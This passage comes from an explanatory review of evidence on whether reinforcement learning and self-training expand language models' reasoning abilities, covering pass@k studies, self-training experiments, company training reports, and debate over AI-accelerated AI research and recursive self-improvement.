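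Fang Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including several ProRL authors, re-tested the ProRL models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question and recorded which questions it solved at least once. The second ProRL model and its base model both solved 2,388 of the 3,404 questions. The ProRL model solved another 48 that the base model missed, and the base model solved another 175 that the ProRL model missed. If training had changed nothing, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses.

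Results for the first ProRL model support both sides of the dispute. On three kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring a network, it kept its lead over the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. On another set of hard colouring puzzles, it answered 96% correctly on the first attempt against the base model's 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a puzzle about counting legs, it solved 28% against the base model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% against 40% with 1,024.

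One explanation for the disagreement is that base models have already been trained heavily on mathematics, so further training can add more in unfamiliar subjects. The counts only partly support this. Outside mathematics there were 39 of the 48 gains, but also 113 of the 175 losses.

The starting model may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. But 32 attempts per problem are too few to rule out that the model could already solve the apparently new problems on rare occasions.

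### Gains hidden by larger losses

Pass@256 can fall while a model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve even more old ones. Jinkun Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked newly solved problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes, with eight attempts per problem in each pass. On three other tests, the base model had failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, but by the end it solved only 38. By then it could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

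Many of these changes could be luck. If a problem's success rate stays the same and one of 512 attempts succeeds, that success is equally likely to fall in either batch of 256. With five successes, the chance that all fall in the second batch is about 3%. Only three of the 38 final gains had at least five correct answers, whereas the base model had at least five on 32 of the 152 losses. The evidence for real gains is therefore much weaker than the count of 70 suggests, but the evidence for losses is strong.

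Jinkun Chen and colleagues blame the losses on training that continues after it has stopped being useful. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two of the tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Most updates went to problems that the model could already solve. When they instead updated only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder tests they tried. These updates have no correct answer to reinforce, so they only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports that a related method, which concentrates updates on the worse answers, largely preserves the base model's variety.

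The full method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model solves in at least half of its attempts. It matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests, but its single-attempt accuracy was somewhat lower than that of ordinary training. The only sizeable improvement was on AIME 2025, where the share of problems solved rose from 53.3% to 63.3%. This is a difference of three problems out of 30, measured in a single training run.

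Preserving the base model's successes is easier than finding new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model needs some outside structure before it can solve problems just beyond its reach. In theorem proving, the easier problems supplied that structure.

### Learning to combine steps

Nobody can be sure what an ordinary language model learned in pretraining. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The language has rules for replacing certain strings with shorter ones. For example, "ae" might become "c", and "bc" might become "a". The model had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model needs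 shortcuts.

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by reducing "bae" straight to "a", and it reused these combinations on other problems. Similarly, when Qwen3-4B was trained to simplify logic circuits, it found short solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

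Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, as in STaR, improved the model faster than reinforcement learning at first, then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to invalid steps, which fine-tuning copied whenever they appeared in a successful answer. Reinforcement learning compares successful and failed answers to the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failed ones. If this carries over to other tasks, crossovers in STaR-style loops are weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning could achieve with the same verifier.

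The base model had already learned every rule, but it could not solve the hard problems because of the token limit. The experiment therefore shows that training can combine steps a model has already learned into new procedures, but not that it can teach the model a step it lacks.

### Accuracy and variety over several rounds

Most of these experiments used one continuous training run. *Progress or Regress?* (Ting Wu, Li and Liu, 2025) studied separate rounds with three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Each model was first fine-tuned on a dataset's reference answers. In up to four further rounds, the model wrote 50 answers to each question, which were marked right or wrong using an answer key. One version fine-tuned the model on the right answers, another used direct preference optimisation on pairs of right and wrong answers, and a third alternated between the two methods.

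First-try accuracy generally rose and then levelled off or slipped. With fine-tuning alone, Llama-2-7B went from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K. On MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, Llama-3-8B gained only 0.4 points.

Ting Wu and colleagues then gave the round-one model the problems that Mistral-7B had first solved in later rounds. With up to 64 attempts, the round-one model solved nearly all of them. This result is more convincing for programming than for CommonsenseQA, where it means little because random guessing among five options would almost always succeed within 64 tries.

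Both right and wrong answers became less varied over the rounds in wording, meaning and the equations used. Models trained on GSM8K's word problems also got worse at the unfamiliar algebra questions in MATH, in the two versions of the training that included further fine-tuning.

The version with preference optimisation alone improved on those questions, but the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. Ting Wu and colleagues interpret this as progress on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. However, the relative gap would also widen if accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on easy problems and stayed at 10% on hard ones, so a wider gap doesn't establish that performance on hard problems got worse.

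*KARL* (2026) reports a more favourable result for agents, which work through a task over many actions. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the trained agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16. However, the comparison stops at 16 attempts, and the crossovers in mathematics mostly appeared at higher numbers of attempts.

### A loop with an exact checker and no teacher

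Strozzi designed an experiment to separate amplification from compounding. The model was a compressed version of Qwen3-4B, small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. Each task gave the model two examples of a text transformation, such as "Zoe Lee" becoming "L" and "Al Roy" becoming "R", and the model had to write a short program that also worked on examples it hadn't been shown. A task generator created the tasks by applying random transformations to names, dates and email addresses. An exact interpreter checked the answers, and no larger model was involved.

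The starting model had already trained on transformations with up to three parts. In each of two rounds, the model attempted new tasks, and the next model trained only on the programs that passed every check. Strozzi tested the models on 200 easy tasks with up to three parts and 200 hard tasks with up to four, and repeated the whole loop four times.

The average gain in pass@8 fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on easy tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on hard ones. Scores were still only around 50%, so a shortage of unsolved tasks did not cause the slowdown. Strozzi writes that every run slowed on both sets, but the detailed results for the first run show 76, 84 and then 92 hard tasks solved, an equal gain each round. When Strozzi re-tested that run's models with six different choices of visible examples, the hard-task gain rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.9 points. Two rounds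 are too few to show whether such a run would have kept improving.

The comparison at large k is clearer. The table gives the results for the first run.

| | Easy, 8 attempts | Easy, 64 attempts | Hard, 8 attempts | Hard, 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts, the starting model solved more tasks than the self-trained model in all four runs, by 6 to 13 easy tasks and 7 to 15 hard ones. Extra attempts helped less after self-training. On easy tasks, going from 8 attempts to 64 added 22 points before self-training and 8.5 after.

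The training data grew more varied over the same rounds, with the number of different correct programs per solved task rising from 2.79 to 4.05. This figure is a poor warning sign for lost coverage. A model that succeeds more often also writes more correct programs to count, so the figure can rise even while the model stops solving some tasks altogether.

Strozzi also trained a second copy of the model as a critic, which chose among programs that fitted both visible examples. The critic raised the share of tasks with a correct final choice by 9.1 percentage points over simpler selection. All of that gain came on tasks where the candidate programs disagreed about the unseen examples. The critic was not used in the self-training, and it had fewer meaningful choices to make as the candidates became more alike.

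Some apparent breakthroughs were probably due to bad luck in the first measurement. The types of task that went from no successes to a few each had at most five tasks in the test, and similar types with more tasks had never been at zero. Strozzi extends this criticism to ProRL's claim about problems the base model never solved. The criticism is weaker against the re-test by Fang Wu and colleagues, because they used at least 1,024 attempts per question.

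The experiment used only one model, one artificial programming language and two rounds of self-training. The loop also had no mechanism for exploring unusual programs. Strozzi accepts that the lack of compounding may be specific to this kind of loop rather than true of self-training in general.

### What large k can and cannot measure

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) also points out that a large k lets models succeed by lucky guessing. This matters even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform random guessing would find a given answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model with more varied answers has more chances to be lucky than a trained model that repeats itself, which could exaggerate the base model's lead. On AIME 2024, Fang Wu and colleagues found that the base model solved 93.3% of the problems and the first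 ProRL model solved 83.3%, with 8,192 attempts each, a difference of three problems.

Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, the base model had a sound solution in five of the six clear cases, and the trained model had one in four of six. Luck therefore explains some of the successes at large k, but far from all. Luck is even less likely to explain the crossovers in programming, or in Strozzi's tasks, where an answer has to pass several checks.

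A more basic difficulty is deciding when a problem counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* says that training expands a model's abilities only if the model can then solve something the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. But as Fang Wu and colleagues observe, a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero. By this strict definition, the base model could already solve almost any problem with a written solution, given enough attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that training needs a correct answer to start from. In practice, that answer has to appear among the limited number of samples drawn during training.

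A problem should count as new only if the model could not solve it before training within a realistic number of attempts, and the number chosen can determine the test's result. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described it as debated whether training lets models solve new problems.

The distinction between gaining a new ability and amplifying an existing one also matters less in practice than in theory. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 50% is only amplification, but someone using the base model would need about 1,000 attempts per success and a reliable way to recognise the correct answer. A checker can do this for proofs and programs, but in most other work a correct answer is of little use if it can't be told apart from the wrong ones.

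Becoming more reliable at small steps can also let a model solve longer tasks, as in the earlier example of a ten-step proof, where the success rate per step rose from 30% to 50%. Testing single steps would show only amplification, but if both models had 1,024 attempts at the whole proof, probably only the trained model would solve it.

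## What is known of the loops inside AI companies

Most of the experiments described so far used small models and ran for only a few rounds. AI companies train far larger models and can use many more questions, checkers and human annotators, so their loops may behave differently. Outsiders know this work only through what the companies publish, which Chen and colleagues warn hides the most advanced part of the field. Companies also have little reason to describe loops that failed.

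### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In each round, the best model so far wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences picked the best one. Meta fine-tuned on the chosen answers, then trained the model to favour the kinds of answer that people had ranked higher. Because people supplied new prompts and ranked the latest models' answers in every round, it is impossible to tell from the final scores how much of the improvement came from repetition rather than fresh data.

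Programming gave a clearer test. The two smaller Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, improved considerably when they trained on code written by the largest one, with 405 billion. The largest model gained nothing from training on its own code and sometimes got worse. Meta then added execution feedback. The model wrote programming problems inspired by snippets of real code, solved them, and wrote tests for its solutions. Software ran the tests and returned any errors, and the model tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. With this check, the model could learn from its own code over several rounds. The check could still miss errors, because a model that misunderstands a problem can write a wrong solution and a test that accepts it.

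*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a similar contrast for GLM-4.6, a large open model, on tasks that require many actions. After fine-tuning on 1,181 of its own unfiltered attempts, the model averaged 0.205 across five tests, well below its starting score. When fine-tuned on the same number of selected attempts, it averaged 0.421, above its starting score.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, got a much larger gain from a single long run of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the company's base model, V3, on questions with checkable answers and no worked examples. Single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and its output was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages.

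1. It fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which human annotators had helped to prepare.
2. It applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other questions with checkable answers.
3. The model from stage 2 answered a wide range of questions. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct and readable answers, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and used them all to fine-tune the original V3 base model again.
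4. It applied reinforcement learning once more, with checkers for reasoning and reward models for everything else.

Accuracy on AIME after each of the four stages was 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. Stage 3 is the closest to a round of self-training with a restart, and it added about four points, or roughly one more problem out of 30. The final model scored only 1.9 points above R1-Zero on this test. Selection and retraining mainly made the model's output more readable and the model more versatile, while most of the gain in reasoning came from reinforcement learning against a checker.

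### Technical reports of 2026

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more elaborate version of this sequence. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics, programming and work with software tools. It then combined them into one model by distillation. The final model writes its own answers to prompts, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists by minimising

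Σ wᵢ × D(F‖Eᵢ).

Here F is the final model, Eᵢ is a specialist, wᵢ is the weight given to that specialist, and D is the divergence between the predictions of F and Eᵢ. The specialists all started from the same base model, so this stage merges skills they learned in separate training runs.

| Stage | What the model generates | What enters from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Nothing by design; DeepSeek filters out mass-produced machine text to avoid model collapse | More than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents |
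| Fine-tuning of specialists | Nothing stated | High-quality examples for each field |
| Reinforcement learning of specialists | Answers, and grades for answers that are hard to check | Prompts for each field, rule-based checks, software tests, grading rubrics and a small set of human annotations |
| Distillation | Answers from the final model | Predictions from the specialists |

The most unusual part of DeepSeek's loop is that the model being trained grades its own answers against a rubric when a task has no simple check. Reinforcement learning also trains it to grade better. In Sun and colleagues' equations, the total gain is larger when the verifier improves along with the solver. DeepSeek reports that the scoring is robust and needs few human annotations. But in some of the smaller experiments, self-grading also looked robust for hundreds of steps before it collapsed. Rubrics written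 outside the loop may keep DeepSeek's scoring stable.

Two smaller projects follow R1's pattern more closely. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical tasks. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote four reasoned solutions to each of many existing questions that had only short answers. The team favoured questions on which the retained solutions agreed, retrained from the original pretrained model, and began a second stage of reinforcement learning.

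*MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones, computers and websites. Its developers trained a specialist model for each field by letting it act in that field's environment. The specialists then attempted tasks from the earlier fine-tuning data, and a strong separate model judged the results. The developers fine-tuned a single model for one pass on the roughly 90,000 successful attempts. Here too the prompts were reused, and the new information came from the environments and the judge.

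In these three projects, a company or team runs the loop once or twice while making a single model. None of them is reported to be a chain in which each released model writes the training data for the next. DeepSeek-V4 inherits a good deal from its predecessors, but according to its report, the inheritance is mainly a training procedure adapted from V3.2 and a pretraining corpus that builds on V3's.

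### Falling prediction error at OpenAI

If self-training compounded inside companies, progress from one model to the next should speed up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provides some evidence that it has, in measurements of how well OpenAI's base models predict text they haven't trained on. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposes that developers use such measurements as a shared basis for safety standards.

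*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models on held-out code from OpenAI. Log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and it falls as predictions improve. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. The second line covers only about nine months, but it drops by about 0.12 in that time, more than the first line drops in five years.

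This acceleration is poor evidence for self-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn most directly from their own answers. The timing also doesn't fit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Training on a model's own answers therefore improved OpenAI's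 models a great deal while the loss curve was nearly flat, so the later steep fall must have come mostly from something else.

The sharp bend in the published curve may have a fairly ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used spare computing power. That would produce such a bend with no help from AI. This account is only a reconstruction from public remarks and reporting, but the published curve doesn't rule it out. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from using more compute.

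The bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it changes when a new model divides text into tokens differently, as OpenAI's newer models do. The held-out dataset is also small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, but doubts there is one himself.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had much closer access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the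 current acceleration to help from AI, and thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. With the same share at the low end of the range, AI would have raised it by only 8%. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

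METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Even if the 80% figure is right, it doesn't measure self-training. It covers everything AI does to help researchers, such as writing code and running experiments. That help can speed up the development of a new model even if an earlier model wrote none of its training data. Self-training can also happen without researchers working any faster, so evidence of faster research isn't evidence of gains from self-training, or the reverse.

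Another explanation gives self-generated training a larger role and AI assistants a smaller one. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, compares the companies' results over time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and its progress was roughly linear before and after. On this account, Anthropic's acceleration may simply come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it adopted later than OpenAI did. That would be a large benefit from training on a model's own answers, but it would raise the pace only once, whereas compounding should keep raising it.

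### Why the cause is hard to identify

Compute, algorithms, data and the amount of AI-written code all changed over the same period, so a faster trend in capability can't be attributed to any one of them. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. At about that time, companies also spent more computation on each answer, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such tasks. If so, the benefits of that training may be concentrated in the kinds of work companies train for.

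A new model can improve a lot on its predecessor before post-training begins. DeepSeek reports that on a test of factual knowledge, the base model of DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 28.3% and that of V4-Pro scored 55.2%. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many weights, a new architecture and a different pretraining corpus. Someone who compared only the finished models might credit post-training with gains that the base model already had.

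Better data needn't be synthetic, either. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets let a model reach the same scores with a twelfth of the computation, while the newer model designs and training methods cut it to about a quarter. The datasets improved through broader collection of web pages and better extraction and filtering. The experiment was far smaller than a company's training run and didn't cover 2026, but it shows that ordinary work on data can matter more than new algorithms.

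A company could separate these causes by training two versions of a model with the same compute, code and human data, and giving only one of them its predecessor's output. Repeating the comparison over several generations would show whether the benefit grows. Meta did something like this for one skill, programming, when it developed Llama 3, and found no benefit until it added execution feedback to the loop.

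### Whether AI-assisted research will keep speeding up

Public debate is mostly about this wider loop, in which AI does the work of AI researchers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues that progress will slow in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026. Lambert accepts that models now help to improve models, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Runaway improvement would require the loop to run without outside help, produce larger gains each time and never lose efficiency, and Lambert thinks friction will prevent this.

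One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's test loss, while building a leading model means balancing many goals at once. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful product. Another source of friction is that companies have limited compute, and people will keep deciding which expensive experiments get it.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. The reasoning follows Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If a share p of the work can be divided among N workers and the rest can't, the job speeds up by a factor of

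1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If agents can share 90% of a research project and the other 10% has to wait for human judgment or for experiments to finish, ten agents make the project 5.3 times as fast and 100 make it 9.2 times as fast. Even 10,000 can't make it more than ten times as fast. Lambert adds that copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, which resembles the loss of variety in many self-training loops. Extra agents would then speed up the project even less than in this calculation.

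Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, presents the strongest evidence on the other side. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one standard exercise, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. Its average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

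In a more open-ended project, Claude agents designed and ran their own experiments to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week. This result and the earlier one still fit Lambert's description fairly well, since people set a clear score for each task and the method from this project didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

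Anthropic's main argument is that most research is incremental work of this kind, and that automating it would bring compounding gains even if people continued to set the direction. Amdahl's law gives a reason to doubt that the gains would keep compounding. If people must do 5% of the work, automating the rest makes research at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but the speed-up would stop growing unless the human share kept shrinking.

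The dispute therefore depends largely on whether models can learn research judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked various models what to do next. Another model, given the outcome of the work, rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that the choice of moments favours the AI, so these figures don't show that it has better judgment than the researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, though it depends on a model's ratings.

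*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Whether progress accelerates depends on the combined strength of the three links. Suppose one generation improves by 10 points on some scale. If each later gain is 80% as large as the one before, the next three gains are 8, 6.4 and 5.1 points, and the total never passes 50. If each is 120% as large, the next three are 12, 14.4 and 17.3 points, and the gains keep growing.

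Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate without more compute. A doubled pace contradicts the view that a shortage of compute would block any large speed-up, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Some methods also help only in very large training runs, so a company can't benefit from them by adding researchers alone. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this weakens the case for acceleration, but probably only slightly.

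*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is less cautious in forecasting recursive self-improvement (RSI). It stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and says a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR's finding is the most direct challenge to Lambert's forecast, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A single doubling is compatible with both forecasts, though a second one without a matching increase in compute would be much harder to reconcile with Lambert's.
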